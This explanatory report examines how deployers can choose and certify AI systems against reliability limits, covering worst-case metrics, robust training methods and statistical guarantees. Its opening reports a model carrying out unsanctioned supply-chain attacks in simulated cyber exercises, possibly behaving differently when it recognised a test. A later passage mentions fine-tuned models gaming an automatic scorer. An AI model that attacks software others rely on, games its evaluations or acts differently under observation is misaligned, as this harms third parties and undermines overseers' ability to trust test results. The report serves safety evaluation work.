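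The UK's AI Security Institute tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cyber exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set of tests.

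A deployer with a limit of 10% would have had to reject GPT-6 Astra but could have kept GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and some of the behaviour may have depended on the model recognising a simulation. Customers receive the model with its safeguards, so the rate with safeguards is the one to compare with the limit.

### What a reversal requires

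For a deployer who would otherwise buy the system with the best average, a reversal is possible only if a more reliable system comes fairly close on the average. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a group makes up a share β of cases, then

> average error = β × (error in the group) + (1 − β) × (error elsewhere)

If a system's error rate is Δ points higher in a group that makes up a share β of cases, it can have the better average only if its error rate on the other cases is more than βΔ/(1 − β) points lower. System A's error rate is 30 points higher than B's on handwritten letters, which are a tenth of all letters, so A must be more than 3.3 points better on typed letters, and it is 4 points better. If half of all letters were handwritten, A would have to be more than 30 points better on typed letters, which is impossible because B misroutes only 6% of them. The constraint can therefore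 change the choice most easily when failures are concentrated in a small share of cases.

The same formula shows how close the averages must be for a rival to beat B on average but do worse on handwriting. B's mistakes on typed letters amount to 5.4% of all letters, so a rival that made no mistakes on typed letters would gain 5.4 points on the average. If a rival's average is better than B's by more than 5.4 points, it must therefore also be better on handwriting. A rival that is 3 points better on average could be as much as 24 points worse on handwriting, and one that is 0.6 points better, as A is, could be as much as 48 points worse.

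The same arithmetic applies to CVaR, because the average is also α times CVaR plus (1 − α) times the average of the remaining losses. Product X's slowest 5% of letters take an average of 7 days longer than Y's, but X only has to be 0.37 days faster on the other 95% to match Y's overall average. It is 0.58 days faster on those letters, so its overall average is lower.

When a deployer buys the cheapest system above a performance floor, it matters less whether the systems have similar averages. The more reliable system may have a much better average and be rejected only because it costs more.

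The systems must also differ in reliability by more than the measurement error. The 30-point loss on CheXpert is an average over many models, whereas the three-minute difference between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be noise. A deployer who acts on a difference that small may give up average performance without gaining any reliability.

A limit on the tail also needs graded losses to change which system is chosen, because CVaR cannot reverse a ranking by accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. Limits on groups, contexts or repeated runs can change the choice without graded losses. For example, Yang and colleagues trained models whose answers were either right or wrong, and the choice of selection rule still made a large difference to performance on the worst group.

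Finally, the limit has to fall between the two systems' reliability scores. For A and B, this means a minimum on handwriting above 60% and no higher than 90%. If the preferred system also has the best reliability score, no limit can replace it with another candidate. This was true of Open Assistant among the 12 language models, and of Claude Opus 5 compared with Kimi-K3 on Li and colleagues' business tasks.

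## Whether training for the worst cases beats selecting for them

Applying a reliability limit can yield a reliable system only if the shortlist contains one. Developers can try to produce one by training with a robust objective, such as Group DRO or CVaR. They can also train in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss, and keep the version that does best on its worst group. Experiments have given different results for how much a robust objective improves on this second approach, partly because some researchers tuned their ordinary models much more thoroughly than others.

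### Networks that fit every training case

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA (in which blond men are the smallest group) and MultiNLI (which tests whether one sentence contradicts another). Their networks could fit almost every training case, so there was little training error for Group DRO to reduce. The remaining errors appeared only on new cases.

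They then used two methods to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared parameters, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. They raised the constant from its usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which means training for fewer passes through the data. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

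| Dataset and setting | Average, ordinary | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
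| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points. The Waterbirds networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly, but evidently still differed in what they had learned.

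The stronger penalty and early stopping made ordinary training worse on the rare groups in both image datasets. A network that can't fit every training example has to get some wrong, and the 56 training images of waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the total, so misclassifying them barely affects the average. Group DRO gives these images more weight so that the network does not neglect them. It reduced average accuracy by at most 4.1 points compared with an ordinary network at standard settings. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

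Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest Waterbirds group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

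### Robust objectives without groups

Another difficulty is that robust objectives that use no group labels may produce the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this tends to happen in classification with DRO over a divergence ball, which allows the weight of each case to change separately.

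When every answer is either right or wrong, the error rate under the worst distribution in the ball depends only on the original error rate e. For a small χ² ball of radius ρ, this worst error rate is e + √(2ρe(1 − e)). With ρ = 0.25, the worst error rate in the letter-routing example is 22.3% for system A and 23.7% for system B, so A still ranks first.

Developers usually train with a smoother loss, such as log loss, but this may not help. Hu and colleagues show that if a model could represent any function and the developer knew the true distribution, robust training would have a solution that gives the same answers as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also show that for models that give a single score, as in yes-or-no classification, any solution robust training settles on could have come from ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that rises faster as a prediction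 gets worse. Robust training multiplies each case's effect on the parameters by a weight that rises with its loss, and a steeper loss does the same.

Under mild conditions, ordinary training with the steeper loss still aims for the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution. Such training is also more sensitive to outliers, which fits Zhai and colleagues' results on COMPAS.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to group the data and require every case in a group to have the same weight. For a small χ² ball, the worst error rate is then the average error rate plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the group error rates, with each group counted in proportion to its size. If the groups are typed and handwritten letters and ρ is again 0.25, the worst error rate is 13.9% for A and 7.2% for B, which reverses their order.

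They tested both versions with linear classifiers on eight datasets, treating each class as a group. Compared with ordinary training, the version without groups had a higher ordinary error rate on all eight datasets and a higher error rate under the worst change in class proportions on five. The grouped version reduced that worst error rate on seven of the eight, but usually raised the ordinary one. On Adult, a census dataset, the worst error rate fell from 30.4% to 19.1% while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The trade-off was much less favourable on a dataset of letters of the alphabet, with subdivisions of the classes as groups, where the worst error rate fell from 52.1% to 43.0% but the ordinary one almost doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

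### Tuning the ordinary model

Even when group labels are available, a developer may not need Group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and batch size (the number of cases in each training step), and ran each combination five times. They kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

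Sagawa and colleagues had also selected ordinary models by worst-group accuracy in one of their comparisons, but they varied fewer settings. The table gives the worst-group test accuracies from both studies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Narrower search, ordinary | Narrower search, Group DRO | Wider search, ordinary | Wider search, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
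| CelebA | 47.8 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 |

Group DRO's lead over ordinary models shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, almost entirely because the ordinary models improved. Much of its original advantage on these datasets therefore probably came from comparing it with poorly tuned models. On MultiNLI the lead stayed at 10 or 11 points, so a wider search did not match the benefit of a robust objective there.

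### Balancing the data and changing the selection rule

Idrissi and colleagues also tested simpler ways to help rare groups. Subsampling discards cases at random until every group, or every class, is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the cases but draws them so that each group or class appears equally often during training. They compared these methods with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to cases that a first model got wrong.

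The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three datasets above and CivilComments. In the middle column, the developer keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy in validation, and in the last column, the one with the best average accuracy in validation.

| Training method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5 | 57.9 |
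| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes subsampled | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Classes reweighted | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Groups subsampled | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Groups reweighted | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Selecting by average accuracy lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by between 10.4 and 24.4 points. Group DRO lost 14.9 points, which left it well below an ordinary model selected by its worst-group accuracy. If a developer starts with ordinary training and selects by average accuracy, changing only the selection rule adds 15.6 points, and then switching to Group DRO adds another 7.0. A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore probably put them in the validation set. Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy is a reasonable substitute when there are no group labels.

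Subsampling the groups came within 1.7 points of Group DRO and took about 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. On Waterbirds it would have kept only 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each group, yet its worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for Group DRO, a difference within the margin of error.

Subsampling also depends less on penalties and early stopping. Training with only a weak penalty and no early stopping lowered the best worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points for subsampling and 10.3 points for Group DRO. The behaviour of a simple linear classifier may explain why. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, long training moves it towards the position farthest from the nearest cases on either side. Reweighting the cases does not change that position, but removing some of them can.

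MultiNLI was the main exception, with a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% for subsampling and 78.0% for Group DRO. Only 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut doesn't help on most of them and the model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling to equal groups discards about 96% of the pairs, which removes much of what the model could have learned. Without MultiNLI, subsampling has the higher average, at 82.2% compared with 81.3%.

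Idrissi and colleagues suggest that benchmarks that a model can solve with so little data may be too easy. If so, the near-tie on the other three datasets is weak evidence about harder tasks, and a developer with plenty of computing time has reason to try both methods.

### Patient groups in health records

Outcomes for some groups of patients may be hard to predict even when no misleading shortcut is involved. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied five prediction tasks using health records. Three used records of 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, or readmission within 30 days. The other two used intensive care records to predict death in hospital.

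They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on all patients against separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selecting models by their worst-group performance, and five forms of Group DRO. None of the alternatives consistently beat ordinary training with ordinary selection on average, on the worst group or on each group separately.

In predicting in-hospital deaths at Stanford, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.83 overall but only 0.73 for the youngest and oldest patients, which suggests there was room for improvement. Selecting models by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not raise worst-group AUC, and it made the predicted probabilities less accurate. When patients were grouped by age, Group DRO made the predicted probabilities slightly more accurate for the oldest patients but reduced the AUC for younger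 ones. The changes to sampling and selection typically did better than Group DRO and needed less tuning.

One difficulty is that log loss depends on how common the outcome is. About 4.1% of the Stanford patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. Predicting the group's average rate for every patient would give a log loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Group DRO would therefore tend to favour the older patients even if the model already predicted as well as possible for everyone. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss, much as regret subtracts a group's intrinsic difficulty. This reduced the harm to younger patients but did not produce a consistent gain.

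The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to Group DRO, because the researchers trained it with the learning rate, network size and dropout (another safeguard against overfitting) that had worked best for ordinary training. They did allow early stopping, one of the settings in which Group DRO had worked on images. Some groups were also too small for modest gains to be detectable. But if the main problem is that a group's records contain too little information, giving them more weight will not add any. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more cases from the group or recording something more informative about each patient.

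### Errors that lead to collisions

The case for training for the worst cases is stronger when the ordinary loss doesn't measure harm. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) studied software that detects other aircraft in camera images and estimates their positions. A controller uses these estimates to decide whether to climb or descend. Ordinary training penalises errors by their size, even though one error may cause a collision and another of the same size may have no effect.

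They used simulation to estimate the risk ρ(s, ε) of making an error ε when the true situation is s. The risk is the CVaR of the later costs, assuming that the software goes on to make errors typical of such a system. They then trained the software to minimise

> L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

where ŝ is the estimated situation, L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight on risk.

In a simpler test, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright using estimates of its angle from camera images. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push it back, but an estimate of 0 makes the controller do nothing. The ordinary loss is the same for both errors, but ρ is higher for the second. Adding the risk term increased the average time before the pendulum failed from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500.

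Corso and colleagues also used ρ to guide data collection, gathering more training examples of situations in which an error would greatly increase the risk. With only 50 training examples, this increased the pendulum's average time before failure from 152 steps to the full 500. In the aircraft application, risk-driven design reduced the risk of collision by up to 37% compared with an ordinary baseline.

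These gains come from information that the ordinary loss doesn't include, so they don't conflict with the results on health records. A developer could use the same information for selection, by training several ordinary systems and keeping the one with the fewest collisions in simulation. The experiments compare risk-driven training with an ordinary baseline, so they don't show how much of the gain selection alone could achieve. Selection would help little if every ordinary system made the same dangerous errors.

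### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to earn a high average reward without changing too much. In 2024 Chaudhary and colleagues introduced a risk-averse version that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction α of the model's possible responses to each prompt.

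In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this method at several values of α on three tasks: answering prompts without causing harm, finishing film reviews in a positive tone, and continuing text without becoming toxic. Their main results don't include a model trained on average reward, so the table uses the nearest substitute, a model trained on the worst 90% of responses, and compares it with one trained on the worst 10%. Higher scores are better, and the score on the worst 80% of responses is the closest to an overall average.

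| Task | Worst 20%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 20%, trained on worst 90% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the tail score in all three tasks. It lowered the near-average score only for film reviews, by 0.10, which could easily be chance because scores on that task varied by about 0.25 between training runs. The tail gain of 0.37 for film reviews is also uncertain, because it is only a little over two standard errors with five runs of each model.

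The researchers also tested selection by training five models, each at a different value of α, and picking whichever did best on the worst 20% of responses. The selected scores were 8.48, 0.66 and −0.105, almost the same as the 8.58, 0.68 and −0.104 of models trained for the worst 20%. Selection worked because the shortlist included a model trained on the worst 10%. If it had contained only the models trained on the worst 70% and 90%, the best score for avoiding harm would have been 5.57.

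Liu and colleagues propose a single model that takes α as an input, so that a deployer can change how cautious it is without retraining. α determines how the model combines several small sets of extra parameters, which together make it about 1% larger. They trained it with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, using a second network to predict the threshold t for each prompt and α. On the worst 20% it scored 8.54, 0.67 and −0.105, again close to the specialised models. A model without this training scored only 0.98 for avoiding harm when the desired α was put in its prompt.

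The main scores come from the same kind of automatic scorer that supplied the training signal, so a model could improve its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. As a check, the researchers had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the responses. The models picked from the shortlist of five won 41% to 51% of comparisons with the single adjustable model, which supports the finding that the two approaches perform similarly. This check doesn't compare training for the tail with training for the average.

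The objective is also narrower than its name may suggest, because it takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. It guards against an occasional bad answer to a question the model usually handles well, but it gives no extra weight to kinds of prompt for which every response is equally bad. A deployer worried about those prompts would still need a worst-group limit or a tail measured across prompts.

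### Larger models

The scores in the table come from Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments on models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, and report that the single adjustable model again performed about as well as models trained for one value of α.

The evidence on groups comes from older and smaller models. Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues used the image network ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. Hu and colleagues used linear classifiers, and Pfohl and colleagues mostly used small networks with one or three hidden layers. None of the four studies included a large generative language model in its comparison.

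Group DRO may be easier to use on such models. Sagawa and colleagues note that developers usually fine-tune pretrained language models for only a few passes through the data, because average accuracy soon levels off. This is a form of early stopping, and it was enough to make Group DRO work with BERT on MultiNLI. A developer who fine-tunes a larger model just as briefly may therefore leave enough training loss in the worst group for Group DRO to reduce. To find out whether Group DRO is worth using, the developer would have to compare the result with an ordinarily trained model that was tuned equally well and selected for its performance on the worst group.

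## How much data it takes to verify a reliability limit

The hospital has to judge from a finite number of letters whether a system meets the limit, however the developer produced it. This takes many letters when the limit concerns rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

A test needs enough trials that an unacceptable system is unlikely to pass. A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 cases has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of completing n trials without a failure, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials.

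Many good systems would fail such a test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few failures treats it more fairly, as these figures for the same limit and confidence show:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 12 | 19,450 | 82% |

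The tester has to choose a row before starting. If they plan 3,000 trials but extend the test to 4,750 after seeing one failure, a system can pass with either no failures in 3,000 trials or one in 4,750. For a system that fails on 1 in 1,000 cases, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

If the limit applies to a group, all the trials must come from that group. Collecting 3,000 trials for the doctor who writes 1.5% of the hospital's letters would mean waiting for 200,000 letters.

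### Bounding the whole loss distribution

With graded losses, the hospital needs to know how far the true distribution could be from the one it observed. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives an answer that holds for any distribution. With n independent cases and a permitted error probability δ, the true share of losses at or below x is within

> ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the observed share, for every x at once. With 1,000 letters and 95% confidence, ε is 4.3 percentage points. All of the observed letters took no longer than the slowest one, but the true share that would do so could be as low as 95.7%. The band therefore can't bound any quantile above about 95.7%. To reach the 99% quantile, the hospital would need more than 18,000 letters.

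Much of this data is needed because the band has the same width everywhere, even though shares near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate than shares near 50%. If the hospital chooses one quantile in advance, it can bound it directly from the ranked losses. The slowest of 299 letters is an upper bound on the 99% quantile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 299 fall below that quantile is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. With 1,000 letters, this method bounds the 95% quantile by the 39th slowest letter, while the DKW band has to use the eighth slowest.

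### The best of many candidates

These calculations are for one system, and a hospital that compares several will tend to pick one that was lucky in testing. Suppose 20 products all misroute 6% of letters and make a serious mistake on 1%, and their errors are independent. In a test on 1,000 letters, the product with the fewest errors will seem to misroute about 4.6%, and the one with the fewest serious mistakes will seem to have a serious-mistake rate below 0.5%. Luck distorts the serious-mistake rate proportionally more because each estimate is based on about ten mistakes instead of 60.

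The same thing happens with pass-or-fail tests. If 20 products each fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, likewise note that among the settings of a finished model, the one with the lowest measured risk may rank first because of sampling variability, especially when data are scarce.

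A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 20 products, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which requires about 6,000 trials without a failure. With 200 products, it requires about 8,300. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a long shortlist adds far fewer trials than a stricter limit does.

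### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, built this correction into a general selection method:

1. Fix the limit r, the permitted error probability δ and the list of candidates.
2. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that it violates the limit. The result is a p-value, the probability of results at least this good from a system exactly at the limit.
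3. Certify the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for multiple tests.
4. Choose any certified candidate, for instance the cheapest or the one with the best average.

The last step can use the same data as the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the certified list meets the limit, so whichever one is chosen also meets it.

In the letter-routing example, the limit on handwriting errors is 15%. Suppose the hospital tests 100 handwritten letters and the measured error rates equal the true ones, so that A makes 40 errors, B makes 10 and C makes 8. The p-values are almost 1 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.03 for C. With three candidates and δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017, so the hospital can't certify any of them. With 400 handwritten letters and the same error rates, B's p-value falls to 0.002 and C's is lower still. The hospital can then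 certify both and buy B, which is cheaper.

Bonferroni uses more data than necessary when the tester already has a good idea which candidates are safest. In fixed sequence testing, the tester ranks the candidates before seeing the data, tests each in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. If the hospital had expected C to be best on handwriting and tested it first, it could have certified C with only 100 letters. The guarantee holds whatever the order, but a poor order can end the test too early. If A had come first, it would have failed and the hospital would have stopped without testing C.

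The method is particularly useful for tuning one system. If the routing software passes a letter to staff whenever its confidence is below a threshold, the hospital could try 1,000 thresholds, starting with the most cautious, and stop before the error rate on the letters the software routes itself could exceed the limit. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so testing in order works much better here than dividing 5% by 1,000.

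### Quantiles and CVaR

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extended these tests from average losses to quantiles and CVaR. The method ranks the observed losses and finds, for each rank, the lowest plausible share of future cases with a loss no higher than the one at that rank. All the bounds hold at once, with the chosen confidence. Together they give an upper bound on every quantile, and averaging that bound over the tail gives an upper bound on CVaR. The hospital can therefore change which of these measures it limits after computing the bounds.

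Their preferred bounds adapt the Berk–Jones statistic, which accounts for the smaller uncertainty near the ends of the distribution. The bounds also ignore ranks that don't affect the tail, so the whole error budget goes to the ranks that do.

They tested the method on software that lists the kinds of object in a photograph. The loss is the average of two shares, the kinds present that the software misses and the absent kinds that it lists. In each of 1,000 trials they used 500 photographs to choose among 500 confidence thresholds, then measured the loss on 1,500 others. The best guarantee for each measure, at 95% confidence, was:

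| Measure | Guaranteed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 90% quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The guaranteed upper bound on CVaR was twice the true value, so a deployer with a limit of 0.3 would have had to reject a threshold that easily met it. The DKW inequality gave a bound of 1, the highest possible loss. After correction for 500 thresholds and a grid of 50 quantiles, its band was more than 11 percentage points wide, too wide to provide any information about the worst 10% of photographs.

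The bounds are conservative partly because they must hold for any loss distribution and partly because the correction does not account for the similarity between neighbouring thresholds. A guarantee at 95% confidence can fail in up to 5% of trials, but the CVaR guarantees did not fail in any of these trials.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, found the same excess caution with only 200 calibration cases and developed a tighter bound. The 200 ranked losses divide the range of possible losses into 201 intervals. If future cases come from the same distribution, every possible set of counts across the intervals is equally likely. For example, with one past loss and two future ones, the chances that zero, one or two of the future losses are higher are each one third. The method draws many sets of counts at random, calculates the CVaR for each as if every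 future loss were at the top of its interval, and sets the bound at a value that only a fraction δ of the results exceed.

On photographs like those above, this reduced the average gap between the chosen threshold's CVaR and the CVaR limit from 0.325 to 0.082. The software could then list 3.3 kinds of object per photograph instead of 6.8 and still meet the limit. An earlier method that relies on large-sample approximations met the limit in only 84% of trials, too few for the confidence required. The new method chooses a threshold by assuming that losses fall steadily as the threshold changes, so it suits tuning one system better than choosing among unrelated products. To choose among those, the hospital would still have to correct for the number of candidates.

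*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies the same tools to the instructions a company gives a language model. In its main illustration, a company wants a chatbot to give helpful answers without toxic ones. The company has five sets of instructions and five worked examples to put in front of users' questions, which makes 25 combinations. It wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of answers score below 0.05 for toxicity. The method returns the combinations that meet this requirement, and the company picks the one with the highest average helpfulness on the same questions.

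This limit is lenient enough to verify with few questions. After a Bonferroni correction for 25 candidates, a combination that gave no toxic answers to 80 questions would pass. With 1,000 questions, a combination could give up to 51 toxic answers, or 5.1%, and still pass.

### Several limits at once

A deployer usually has to verify a performance floor as well as a reliability limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate a p-value for each candidate on each requirement and keep the candidate's largest. If a candidate violates a requirement, its p-value for that requirement is unlikely to be small, so its largest p-value is unlikely to be small either. No further correction for the number of requirements is necessary.

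In the hospital's case, the floor is harder to verify than the limit. With 4,000 letters, of which 400 are handwritten, B's p-value for the handwriting limit is 0.002. But its average error rate of 6.4% is only 0.6 points below the 7% that the floor allows, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The hospital would need more than 8,000 letters to certify B on both the floor and the limit. A test needs more data when the margin between the system and the requirement is smaller, so verifying an average that a system barely meets can take more data than verifying a small-group limit that it meets comfortably.

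The correction matters more with thousands of candidate settings, and Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced Pareto testing in 2022 to reduce it. The tester splits the data in two and uses the first part to find the settings on the Pareto frontier and rank them by how comfortably they seem to meet the limits. The tester then uses the second part for fixed sequence testing in that order. If B were one of 1,000 settings and came first in the order, verifying the floor would take about 4,900 letters in the second part, or 9,800 in total with an equal split. With a Bonferroni correction, it would take about 27,000. For a shortlist of three, splitting the data would require more letters than it saved.

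An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how close such tests can come to the permitted error rate. They tuned two thresholds of an image classifier that lists the likely labels for a photograph, or declines to answer if the photograph seems unlike its training data. The classifier could decline at most 5% of ordinary photographs, and at most 1% of its answers could omit the correct label. They had 8,000 calibration photographs for choosing among about a million pairs of thresholds.

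Testing spread outwards from the safest settings along a graph in which each certified pair of thresholds passed its share of the error budget to its neighbours. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen thresholds broke a limit about 10% of the time, which was the allowed rate. The classifier also declined more than 99% of photographs from a different collection, so meeting the limits had not made it useless.

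### Evaluation before choosing a limit

Learn then Test requires a limit in advance, but a hospital may want to see what is attainable before it sets one. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) lets the deployer shortlist systems by any rule, then uses the same data to put a band around each one's loss distribution. The deployer can read off the guaranteed loss at 70%, 75% or any other attainable level before setting a limit.

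On average, the share of shortlisted systems whose true distribution leaves its band at some point is at most δ. The proof uses e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. With K candidates and M on the shortlist, the bands are wide enough that a true distribution can leave its band only if its e-value reaches K/(δM). Each system for which this happens adds 1/M to the share, and 1/M is then at most δ/K times the e-value. Since each e-value averages at most 1, summing over all K candidates gives an average share of at most δ, whichever systems the deployer shortlisted.

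Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on text-to-SQL, in which a language model turns a question into a database query. The candidates were 43 ways of running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some used the model's first answer, some used the best of several, and others had the model revise its answer repeatedly. The loss depended mostly on whether the query retrieved the right information and partly on how closely it resembled a reference query. They shortlisted the 30 candidates with the lowest average loss on 50 questions.

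Reusing all 50 questions consistently gave better guarantees than splitting them between shortlisting and evaluation. In tests with 100 questions and shortlists of 5, 10 and 20, between 3% and 7% of the bands failed to contain the true values, within the permitted 10%. On BIRD, a second text-to-SQL benchmark, 8.7% of the bands failed. When the researchers reused the data without correction, 37.2% failed.

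The comparison with splitting is of limited value because the splits in the experiment left only 10 to 20 questions for evaluation. With 43 candidates, a shortlist of 30 and 50 questions, the new band extends about 25 points on each side, so it can't bound any quantile above 75%. If shortlisting had used half the questions, the remaining 25 would have given a band just as narrow. The study's guaranteed losses at 90% and 99% for BIRD are also hard to interpret, because with 200 questions the band extends about 13 points on each side, which is too wide to bound either quantile.

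A deployer who picks the shortlisted system with the best band is making a further selection, which a guarantee about the shortlist's average does not cover. That system may look best because its band is one of the few that are wrong. A Bonferroni correction over all 43 candidates gives a band of 26 points, only slightly wider than the new method's, and with 90% confidence every band is right. This covers any choice the deployer makes, so it is probably the better method for buying a single product. The new method is more useful to someone who will use or study many of the shortlisted systems.

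### Cases that differ from the test

All these guarantees assume that the validation cases are independent draws from the distribution the system will face in use. The tissue classifiers that failed at a new hospital could have passed any of these tests beforehand. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases where the validation and deployment distributions differ, but the deployer must know something about how they differ.

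The choice of limit affects how much protection remains when the mix of letters changes. A rise in the share of handwritten letters could invalidate the hospital's certificate if it covers B's average error rate, but not if it covers B's error rate on handwriting. A certificate also applies only to the version tested. Zollo and colleagues note that their method works on models a company can reach only through a supplier's interface, provided the supplier doesn't change the model without telling anyone.

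Failures may not be independent even when the letters are typical. Suppose 3,000 letters come from 30 doctors, 100 from each, and failures on letters by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.01. The estimate of the failure rate is then only as precise as one from about 1,500 independent letters. Similarly, running 600 tasks five times each gives 3,000 results, but if failures depend mainly on the task, those results provide little more evidence about new tasks than running each task once.

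When a limit applies across contexts, the number of contexts tested matters more than the number of letters. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets its limit in at least nine hospitals out of ten, a tester needs to find that it does so in all of 29 randomly chosen hospitals. Testing more letters doesn't make up for testing fewer hospitals, so a million letters from three hospitals would not be enough.

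### When no system passes

A strict limit may leave the certified list empty, even when some candidates are good. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as a valid result, in which the method recommends nothing. With 1,000 letters, even a system that never fails can't be certified to a failure rate much below 0.3%, so a hospital that sets a limit of 0.1% will get an empty list however good the candidates are.

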